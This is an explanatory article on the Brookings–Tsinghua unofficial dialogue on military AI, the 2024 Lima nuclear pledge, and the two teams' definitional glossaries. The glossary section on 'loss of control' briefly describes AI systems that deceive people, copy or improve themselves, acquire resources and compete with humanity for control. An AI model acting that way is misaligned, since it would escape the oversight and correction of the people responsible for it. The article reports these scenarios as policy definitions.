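# Brookings on US–China AI Risk and Governance, 2022–2025

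## Brookings, its China scholars and the official US–China talks on AI

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., whose scholars study economic, social and foreign policy. Since October 2019 it has held unofficial talks on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its scholars have also published essays, policy briefs and forecasts about AI in US–China rivalry. The talks and publications continued after Brookings changed presidents in 2022 and the US administration changed in 2025. The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, then let them lapse for two years.

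### What Brookings is and who pays for it

Robert S. Brookings founded the organisation in 1916 as the Institute for Government Research, according to Ballotpedia's *Brookings Institution*. It now has five research programmes: Economic Studies, Global Economy and Development, Foreign Policy, Governance Studies, and Brookings Metro, which works on cities and regions. Most of the work on China and AI comes from Foreign Policy, which spent $15.4 million in the year to June 2025, and some comes from Governance Studies, which spent $14.1 million.

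Most of Brookings' revenue comes from contributions, grants and contracts. These brought in $78.2 million of its $105.9 million in revenue in 2025, according to the audited accounts in its *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2025). Donors restricted about two-thirds of the $78.2 million to a purpose, a period or both. Most of the remaining revenue came from investments, which were worth $486 million.

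Several donors have a direct stake in AI or in chips. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026), the list of donors for the same year, groups them in bands:

| Donor | Amount, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Minderoo Foundation | $1,000,000–$1,999,999 |
| Amazon | $500,000–$999,999 |
| Meta; Taiwan's representative office in the United States | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Microsoft; Qualcomm (chip designer) | $100,000–$249,999 |
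| Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (chipmaker) | $50,000–$99,999 |

Minderoo, an Australian philanthropy, is the most relevant funder here because it helped organise the talks with Tsinghua. The donor list does not break the sums down by project, so it does not show how much of Minderoo's money went to the talks. No Chinese government body is on the list, which is some evidence that none gave money, since Brookings does not let companies or governments donate anonymously. Brookings also reviews prospective funding from abroad and considers, among other things, whether the funder is democratic.

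Brookings' *Research independence and integrity policies* bar donors from influencing findings and give scholars the final say over their methods and conclusions. These are the institution's own rules, and publishing them does not prove that they work. Each publication represents only its authors' conclusions, and Brookings takes no institutional positions, so two of its scholars can contradict each other on export controls. A headline that begins "Brookings says" therefore nearly always attributes a scholar's view to the institution.

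### John Allen's presidency and resignation

John Allen, a retired four-star Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, was president of Brookings from November 2017 to June 2022. He and Darrell West, a political scientist at Brookings, wrote *Turning Point* (West and Allen, 2020), a book on AI policy for a public that, according to the publisher's description, little understood the technology and widely feared it. A popular glossary grew out of the book. The version Brookings published in October 2021 (Brookings, 2021) has entries ranging from "hyperwar", combat so fast that commanders must make decisions at unprecedented speed, to "Zoom fatigue". Its entry on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can switch among a wide variety of tasks as people do, describes sharp debates over whether it would take 50 years, 100 years or more to develop. This glossary is separate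 from the ones that the American and Chinese teams later wrote together.

The talks with Tsinghua also began under Allen. Fu and Allen (2020) wrote in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that they had "helped lead" three day-long meetings on military uses of AI, the first of them in Beijing in October 2019. Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. CISS, Brookings, Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, organised the series.

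Allen's departure concerned Qatar, not China or AI. In early June 2022 the Associated Press reported on court filings showing that the FBI had seized his electronic data while investigating whether he had illegally lobbied for Qatar in June 2017, before he became president of Brookings. Brookings put him on leave on 8 June, and he resigned on 12 June. Suderman and Mustian (2022), in *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar*, noted that his resignation letter offered no direct explanation and that he denied any wrongdoing. Brookings (2022) gave no reason either when it announced the resignation. Two days earlier, Brookings (2022) had stated that it was not under investigation over Allen's 2017 trip to Qatar and that in early 2019 it had decided not to renew its Qatari funding. Suderman and Mustian (2023), in *Feds drop lobbying probe of retired general, lawyer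 says*, reported, citing Allen's lawyer and an unnamed official, that the Justice Department had closed the case without charges in January 2023.

Ted Gayer served briefly as acting president, and Amy Liu became interim president in July 2022. Brookings (2023) announced the appointment of the economist Cecilia Rouse in summer 2023, and she took over in January 2024. The talks continued through these changes, and the two teams, which had met three times by December 2020, had met eleven times by January 2025. That month, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) brought American and Chinese participants together for a public webinar.

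### The scholars who carried the work on

Ryan Hass is the China specialist among them. Hass served at the US embassy in Beijing from 2009 to 2012 and then, until 2017, handled China, Taiwan and Mongolia on the staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office. According to the curriculum vitae in Brookings' *Ryan Hass* (2025), Hass joined Brookings in 2017, became a senior fellow in April 2020 and became director of the John L. Thornton China Center, part of the Foreign Policy programme, in July 2023. It also lists advisory posts since 2017 at the international consultancies McLarty Associates and the Scowcroft Group.

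Melanie Sisson and Colin Kahl belong to a different centre in the same programme, the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, which works on military affairs and arms control. Sisson has been a senior fellow there since 2021, after posts at the RAND Corporation, the Stimson Center and the defence-software company Govini. Brookings' page *Melanie W. Sisson* lists a policy brief on how to succeed in the AI competition with China, dated 30 September 2022, a week before Washington greatly widened its chip controls.

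Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy from April 2021 to July 2023. By January 2025 he was leading the American delegation in the talks with Tsinghua and was the Sydney Stein, Jr. Scholar at the Talbott Center. His Brookings profile, *Colin Kahl*, now lists him as a nonresident senior fellow there, with his main post at Stanford University. It also lists a seat on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, that ended as of April 2025.

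The Center for Technology Innovation is part of Governance Studies, which West used to direct, not Foreign Policy. Brookings' *Meet our experts* lists Nicol Turner Lee as the centre's director. West is a senior fellow there. Mark MacCarthy, a nonresident senior fellow, has written about the official talks with China, most recently with the technology consultant Carl Schonander. The centre specialises in technology policy, and the opinions in its scholars' essays on China are separate from what participants in the Tsinghua dialogue report.

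### Track I and Track II

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. One example is the meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where American and Chinese officials discussed AI. The officials had instructions, and what they said committed their governments or at least signalled a position.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is an example of Track II, or unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, told Hass that participants explore ideas on which the two countries' policies might overlap. The governments keep "total deniability" about the results and can take up some of them or walk away. Edelman added that serving officials rely on outsiders because they have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of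 every question. He and Hass were defending a format in which they had invested seven years, but his claim for it was modest. He said Track II can never have more access than official (Track I) talks and has to earn its place with better ideas.

The dialogue was unofficial, but its participants included people with government experience. Fu had been a vice-minister, Hass had worked in the White House, and Kahl had recently left one of the Pentagon's most senior posts. Much of their value lies in knowing what their governments could accept, and they may return to government. Their government ties also make it hard for an outsider to tell whether an idea passed from the dialogue to officials or from officials to the dialogue.

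### Official events from 2022 to 2026

The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States greatly widens its export controls, the rules restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| November 2023 | Presidents Biden and Xi meet near San Francisco and agree to official talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Officials hold the first such talks, in Geneva |
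| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan |
| October 2025 | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open a new official dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | After another summit, Washington announces an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
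| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement and no project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the two delegations, whose make-up partly explains why. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance, while the National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington. China seems to have treated the meeting as part of steadying the whole relationship, whereas the Americans seem to have treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about the export controls. Looking back, Hass blames the lack of results on poor diplomatic preparation.

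The Lima pledge came six months later, at the last meeting between Biden and Xi. In the White House's wording, the two sides affirmed the need to keep human control over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, call the pledge the most significant result of the official contacts. They also paraphrase it more loosely than the White House's wording, as an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. The pledge covers the decision to use a weapon but does not mention AI in early warning, intelligence or communications, where software could influence that decision. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had discussed the same idea beforehand, but it is harder to establish whether their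 work led to the pledge.

Trump's return to office in January 2025 changed the American approach. An executive order that month revoked Biden's main order on AI safety and called for a plan to sustain American dominance in AI. The resulting AI Action Plan, released in July, treated AI as a race to win and called for stricter enforcement of the export controls. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at the time, had intensified talk of an arms race. When Camp and Bachman wrote in April 2025, the administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks with China. It did not resume them that year, even at the Busan meeting in October. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), the two sides held no formal discussion of AI risks between Geneva and Trump's visit to Beijing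 on 13–15 May 2026.

The Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that the two leaders had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on any while competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite. He described a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks. On 14 July, about two months after the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) still called the dialogue "proposed" in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

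Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that, after that month's summit, the United States had made its own announcement of a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke afterwards of agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, and that China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the Lima pledge, which covers only nuclear weapons. But the Lima pledge appeared in a White House statement, and Voice of America did not find Bessent's version in any of the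 written statements released after Shenzhen.

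## What participants report about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Almost everything public about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue comes from its participants, and there are no public minutes. Their accounts can show how the meetings worked and what the two teams say they agreed on. They are less reliable on whether the dialogue influenced governments, because participants have every reason to believe their work mattered and outsiders have no record to check their memories against. Some Track II groups publish more. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), which followed a round in Beijing on the digital economy, lists the agreed recommendations and the names of both delegations.

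The fullest account is the webinar that Brookings held on 10 January 2025, with three Chinese and two American panellists. The transcript is machine-generated and garbled in places, with "AI" often appearing as "air". *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a China Daily report (Xu, 2025), has cleaner versions of some quotations. At the webinar, Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, spoke of more than agreeing on "definitions", which the transcript renders as "destinations".

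### Origins, funders and rounds

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, told the webinar that the idea arose in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua hosts. After a session there on AI governance, Brookings asked Fu Ying whether the two sides could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round followed in October. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, traced the project to a conversation he had with "a very senior leader". Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, credit Fu and John Allen. The three accounts name different people but are compatible.

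Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, said part of the reason for it was AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It had convinced many people that AI was advancing fast enough to matter in war. Washington and Beijing were already talking about AI as an arms race, in which each state arms because its rival does and the build-up can end in a war neither wanted. They had little trust in each other and few channels for explaining their intentions. Meserole also believed that useful norms for nuclear weapons had emerged first between two powers and then spread, so he and his colleagues began with the two leading AI powers rather than a larger group.

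The Berggruen Institute and Minderoo paid for the meetings, according to Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl's April 2024 Brookings essay, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. In an interim report on a separate dialogue with Europeans, *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告*, CISS describes taking on research for China's foreign ministry and its ministries of science and finance. This work places CISS's scholars closer to the state than the word "unofficial" might suggest, though it does not make them spokesmen.

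The teams held their ninth round in Munich on 18 February 2024 and had completed eleven by January 2025. Kahl said the twelfth would take place that February, alongside the Munich Security Conference. They had held fourteen by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). This pace fits Xiao and Zhu's statement that the teams kept to about two rounds a year even when U.S.–China relations were at their worst. They met online during the pandemic and otherwise mostly in third countries.

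Kahl had led the American team for "the past couple of years" by the time of the webinar. The Chinese team's membership is better documented. CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue names 17 people, including two retired senior colonels from the National Defense University, a military lawyer and several professors of international relations, and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Xiao and Zhu also disclose that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, so ideas from the meetings could reach both governments. Neither side has published the summaries.

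### How the meetings worked

Meserole put privacy first among the ground rules. Participants agreed at the outset to keep the talks quiet, and he recalled that "a few years" passed before they published anything. The interval was somewhat shorter, since Fu and Allen described the first three meetings in print in December 2020, fourteen months after the first. He also credited dinners and side conversations. The teams had met in person before the pandemic, and he thought those relationships sustained them through the online rounds.

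Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how it understood various topics. Meserole thought the most valuable were on the "failure modes" of AI, the ways such systems go wrong. If American planners believe that China does not understand these failures and will field unsafe systems quickly, they have a reason to skip safeguards themselves so as not to fall behind, and Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side does understand the failures removes the basis for this reasoning. Meserole said this helped participants answer people who wanted to rush military AI into service.

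The argument is sound but incomplete. A state can know exactly how a system might fail and still field it early because it fears losing a war. The memos also showed what a group of experts knew, but the officers who buy and use weapons may know or care less.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenarios. The first were short hypotheticals meant to get participants away from their scripts. They covered the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, AI-enabled disinformation, and the use of nuclear weapons. Schneider was surprised by how readily participants discussed nuclear use. Xiao and Zhu list further topics: lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, intelligent systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle.

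Schneider wrote the scenarios so that a reader could not tell which country had caused the accident, so nobody had to defend their own government before discussing what should happen next. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and each side's choices showed which dangers worried it most. Schneider did not say how those choices differed.

Later, at in-person meetings, the teams moved from discussing scenarios to playing games, with Americans and Chinese on the same side. In one type of game, an AI-enabled mistake during a conventional war threatened to cause unintended escalation. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, came away thinking that AI would give commanders better information faster but also add uncertainties that could lead to escalation. Lu said nearly everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop.

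Some of that agreement came from the way the games were designed. Schneider acknowledged that games can be designed around competition and that these were designed to bring out shared dangers. If the crisis begins with an accident and the players are on one team, they will probably look for a way to stop it. The games provide much less evidence about a crisis in which one government thinks it gains by escalating, or in which each suspects that the other's "accident" was deliberate.

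### What the teams agreed on, and what they did not

Hass and Kahl reported three substantive points in April 2024. The first was that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the rules of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain). The second was that such weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The third was that humans must keep control of, and responsibility for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams had also agreed to write a glossary, because they could not be sure they meant the same thing by their terms. The second point shows why they needed one, since a government could call almost any arrangement "appropriate" oversight.

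The interim report that CISS published the same month lists what CISS calls significant consensus, but the nuclear point does not appear anywhere in the report. Xiao and Zhu also leave it out of their essay, referring only to the important role of humans in crisis management. Chinese institutions may be more reluctant to write about nuclear decisions. Still, the public evidence that the two teams had agreed on the nuclear point before Lima comes from the American side.

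In the same essay, Hass and Kahl proposed an agenda for the official talks about to start in Geneva. They wanted officials to discuss how human oversight could prevent unintended escalation, and to look at dangers both countries face, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, or AI helping someone trying to release a pathogen. They also raised deepfakes, which are realistic fake video or audio. They asked whom officials should call if a fake video of one country's leader spread from the other, and how they would establish where it came from. Xiao and Zhu, writing that month, thought official talks on military AI were unlikely with a US election coming, and that the governments would more readily discuss AI governance in general.

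The clearest disagreement in the webinar concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Schneider defined as AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Hass said the Chinese participants had seemed more doubtful about when or whether it would arrive. Lu, speaking for himself, agreed and said the current technical path, based on ever more data and scale, would not lead to AGI. Dong gave a philosophical explanation, that Chinese thought treats intelligence as learning from experience that never reaches completion, and a commercial one, that Chinese start-ups have less patient investors and must earn money quickly from practical products.

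The commercial explanation is easier to test and seems more useful than the philosophical one. Xiao volunteered that Chinese experts argue fiercely among themselves and that some strongly believe AGI is coming, which is hard to square with a general account of Chinese philosophy. Dong, too, said that many in China expected breakthroughs within about five years. Schneider thought the AGI label mattered less than what leaders believe. A government that thinks its system is generally intelligent may hand it strategic decisions, whether or not researchers agree.

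The other gap concerned published policy. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, Schneider answered after a silence that the United States had issued and publicly discussed its policies, and that the dialogue was still waiting for similar public statements from the Chinese side. Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar on the Chinese team, gives a more favourable picture in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, citing China's Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Initiative and its position paper on military AI. Those texts, however, are addressed to states in general, and outsiders cannot ask whether a country has followed a general call for prudence as they can with a specific rule. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Qi also describes, sets such a rule by requiring senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development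 and again before fielding.

### Did the dialogue help produce the Lima pledge?

At the webinar, Kahl said that the aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions had "come to light" as an area of agreement in the dialogue, and that the teams were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed it. He placed the dialogue's agreement before the presidents' statement but was careful not to say that one led to the other, leaving listeners to infer the link. Forrest went further and, in a muddled passage, seemed to credit the joint glossary.

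In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, R. David Edelman recalls that serious defence officials in each capital once suspected the other side of putting AI on or near the nuclear button. He credits nongovernmental players with having "sustained" the dialogue behind the pledge across administrations, and quiet, politically risky diplomacy with having "accelerated" it.

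The officials involved give a different account of the idea's origin. In the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Chris McGuire traces it to the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body that in 2021 recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. He proposed a similar statement inside the White House that year and remembers Pentagon staff finding it odd. The US then promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of its nuclear policy, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, adds that Britain and France made versions of the commitment later that year and that Washington spent "a couple of years" seeking one from China.

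News reports from the time support this. In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced that the White House would seek a global accord on this point (Deccan Herald, *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). On 2 May 2024, the State Department's Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments (The Japan Times, 2024). When the Geneva talks opened twelve days later, the analyst Paul Scharre described strict human control of nuclear weapons as a low bar for agreement (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

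Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate; in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he said it took nearly a year. He explains that Beijing distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and that agreeing would publicly separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. By either estimate, the negotiation was well under way when the teams published their first glossary in August 2024, so it cannot have begun as Forrest describes.

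Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable but does not credit them with the pledge. Vaddi and McGuire trace the pledge's history without mentioning the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, though Vaddi notes that think tanks had been debating the subject before 2022. Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief when the Nuclear Posture Review came out, so he could have brought the principle to the dialogue.

It is unknown why Beijing changed its mind. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter in Lima pointed out that China had refused only months earlier to sign a text from Seoul ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan replied that he could not speak to China's decision-making. China's change of position is where the dialogue is most likely to have helped. Chinese experts had spent years discussing the subject with Americans,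 and their centre sent reports to the government. They may have made the principle familiar and shown that it was not a trap. But that is a guess, since nobody has described how the decision was made, and other unofficial groups were working on the same question. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* describes a series of meetings among experts from the five recognised nuclear powers.

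On the evidence available, then, Washington had the idea and pursued it through official channels. The dialogue may have eased its acceptance in China.

### What the two governments put their names to

The two governments signed no agreement in Lima, and each published its own summary. Vaddi counts it a win in US–China arms control when the same sentence appears in both summaries, as it did here, though the surrounding text differed. The first column of the table below refers to four texts: the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024); China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024); the fuller summary the ministry posted about three and a half hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024); and the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi, Biden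 affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

| Text | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Need to address AI risks | Prudence in military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed" | Yes | Yes |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, first readout | "stressed" | No | No |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later overview | "affirmed" | Yes | Yes |
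| Xinhua report | "stressed", with "instead of AI" added | No | No |

The overview's wording is close to the American text throughout. Read alone, the first Chinese text would give the mistaken impression that Beijing had accepted the nuclear sentence but not the rest.

The Lima pledge is narrower than some descriptions of it. A country could use AI throughout its nuclear command and control systems, from early warning to communications, and still keep the pledge, provided a person makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. Patricia Kim, another Brookings scholar, writes in the same collection as Edelman that the two countries pledged "to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems". McGuire calls the "no AI" reading "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning. On the Chinese side, Sun Chenghao of CISS writes in the 2026 collection that a complete ban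 is unrealistic and that the two countries should look for red lines they can both accept.

The pledge is also narrower than existing US policy. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that a presidential memorandum of 24 October 2024, three weeks before Lima, repeated that a human should be in the loop for informing nuclear decisions as well as executing them. The pledge omits "informing", so it does not cover software that advises a president.

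Even what counts as a human decision can be unclear. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a general plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the targets. A human approved the plan, but did a human decide on each strike? *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found limited clarity on what states mean by "human control". Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, add that almost a year after the pledge, both countries remained opaque about AI's role in their nuclear command systems. Sullivan presented the pledge in Lima as a basic principle to build on, and said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI.

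### The case against Track II talks

On a Brookings podcast in July 2026, Hass told Edelman that he had heard officials and others doubt that people outside government can achieve much. Edelman replied that outsiders offer deniability and have spare time, and that governments already use something similar. He had worked with a UN group of cybersecurity experts who tried to reach common understandings that governments could then adopt or ignore. Hass added that seven years had taught him to expect "jagged" progress, in which sudden advances follow meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

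This is a fair defence of holding the talks, but if an unproductive meeting may precede a breakthrough and governments may deny using any idea, almost no outcome would count against the format. Xiao's own assessment at the webinar was more restrained. She thought the dialogue had met its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the governments had limited its progress.

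Another worry is that talks can do harm, and Guest and Williams (2024) describe two ways in *Topics for track IIs*. Participants might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more capable systems, since some techniques that make AI safer also make it more useful. They might also reveal how advanced their country's systems are, whether deliberately to build trust or by accident, and a rival that learned of a particular weakness could attack it. Guest and Williams think organisers can avoid most of these risks by choosing topics carefully, such as lessons from regulation or ways an accident might happen. Fictional scenarios fit that advice well. Memos on how AI fails are harmless if they describe failure in general, but they need more care because they could reveal how a participant's own system fails.

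Guest and Williams also note a complaint from US policymakers that Washington has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. Edelman's reply to Hass was that the talks rest on "mutual interest" and not on trust, which implies that neither side should need concessions to attend. But Xiao told the webinar that new sanctions sometimes made the dialogue harder to hold, which suggests that China's willingness to talk about shared dangers depends partly on US trade and technology policy.

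## What the two teams published: the glossaries and a model of military crises

Outsiders must rely on participants' accounts of the meetings, but they can read the two teams' published glossaries and compare them entry by entry. They can also read a later essay on how AI could start a military crisis, with replies from three other participants. None of these texts commits a government to anything. Brookings (2024) warns in its introduction to the American glossary that none of the definitions is official and that government policy will supersede them. The texts are good evidence of how well-connected experts on each side use words, but weaker evidence of how officials use them.

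### Why there are two glossaries

Each team wrote its own glossary so that the other could see exactly how it defined each term. With a shared glossary, the teams would have had to agree on every definition first or choose wording vague enough to hide their differences. Some terms also lack an equivalent. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese working group could offer only the nearest Chinese concepts for "chain of command" and "decision point".

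The entries for "intelligent cluster/swarm systems" differ more. The American team defines them as groups of robots or uninhabited vehicles that coordinate to carry out a task. The Chinese team also defines swarm intelligence, but its first definition, from a national standard, describes a set of AI processors or servers under unified control, which is closer to a data centre than to a swarm of drones. Negotiators discussing a limit on "intelligent clusters" could mean different things and not notice for some time.

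The first lists came out in August 2024. At their twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 more terms, all related to risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings published the nine American definitions on 15 March, and CISS published its report a week later. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) covers one term, "loss of control", and is dated 28 December 2025. CISS posted it on 20 January 2026, the same day Brookings added the American entry.

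### Autonomous weapons

The American team defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and includes weapons that a person supervises and can override.

The Chinese entry has no comparable one-sentence test. It reproduces parts of a working paper that China submitted in 2022 to UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. China argued there that general bans could weaken countries' legitimate defences, and that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

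- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes in or controls any part of its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, setting or target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its functions in ways people cannot predict.

An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must stay under human control, let people intervene at any time and comply with the laws of war.

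A munition that picks its own target after launch but can be recalled is autonomous under the American definition, because it can strike without further action by its operator. Under the Chinese scheme, it lacks the third trait because it can be recalled, so it is not unacceptable if a weapon must have all five traits. In the English text, unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five traits. This most naturally means that all five are necessary, though a negotiator could argue for a looser reading.

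Even without the recall option, the munition would be unacceptable only if it also killed indiscriminately and learned unpredictably. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A ban on the weapons China classes as unacceptable would therefore require any army to give up very little.

Suppose the two countries signed a treaty that banned "autonomous weapons" without defining them. Under the American definition, the ban would cover the recallable munition and defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles while a crew watches. China could maintain that the ban covered only the unacceptable class, and keep the munition. Washington would then accuse Beijing of cheating, and Beijing could sincerely deny it. The drafters would do better to leave out the term and describe the functions they want to ban, such as selecting a human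 target after an operator can no longer call off the attack.

### Meaningful human control

The American entry for "meaningful human control" comes from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The definition has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure the action is lawful; and the weapon's makers have designed and tested it for effective control, with operators properly trained.

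The Chinese group notes that scholars developed the phrase and that it is not an official military term. It is not an official term in the US military either, and the Pentagon's directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Chinese group takes the phrase to mean that a human confirms the weapon's actions at critical points, such as during target verification and just before the strike, so that the decision does not depend only on sensors or software.

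The American test is mainly about how good the human decision is, while the Chinese one is about when a human steps in. An officer with excellent information might launch a well-tested munition into an area that contains only enemy tanks and let it choose among them. That could satisfy the American test, but it fails the Chinese one because nobody confirms the final target. Another officer might approve every step in two seconds, knowing almost nothing about the target. That satisfies the letter of the Chinese test but fails the American one. A good rule would need to cover both the quality of the decision and when a human steps in.

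### Loss of control

The American team uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Possible causes include misalignment, where the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

Li Qiang, a military lawyer at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese entry. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and created one. Under Li's definition, control is lost if a system does not operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

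The "or" makes the Chinese definition much wider. If a targeting program mistakes buses for military trucks and its operators switch it off, the case meets the first half of the Chinese definition because the program failed to do what they intended. It does not meet the American definition, because the operators were still in charge. Li also includes a danger from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, that terrorists might use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans usually call this misuse, since the system is doing what its user wants. If the governments agreed to tell each other about every "loss of control", they would have very different ideas of what to report.

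The definitions share the more dramatic scenarios. The framework that Li quotes describes an AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. Chinese participants had sounded more doubtful than the Americans about artificial general intelligence, but their glossary still includes this scenario.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests that courts have used in international law to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does. A state has "overall control" if it helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as funding, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. Li proposes replacing the armed group with "the AI system" in these tests. A munition that chooses its own target might then be under its owner's overall control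 but not its effective control, since nobody ordered that strike. A drawback is that a government whose weapon had killed the wrong people could use the stricter "effective control" test to argue that it was not responsible for the deaths.

Three weeks after publishing the two entries, the teams met again in Munich, where clarifying the terminology of "loss of control" was still a main subject, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI and International* (2026).

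### Catastrophic and existential risk

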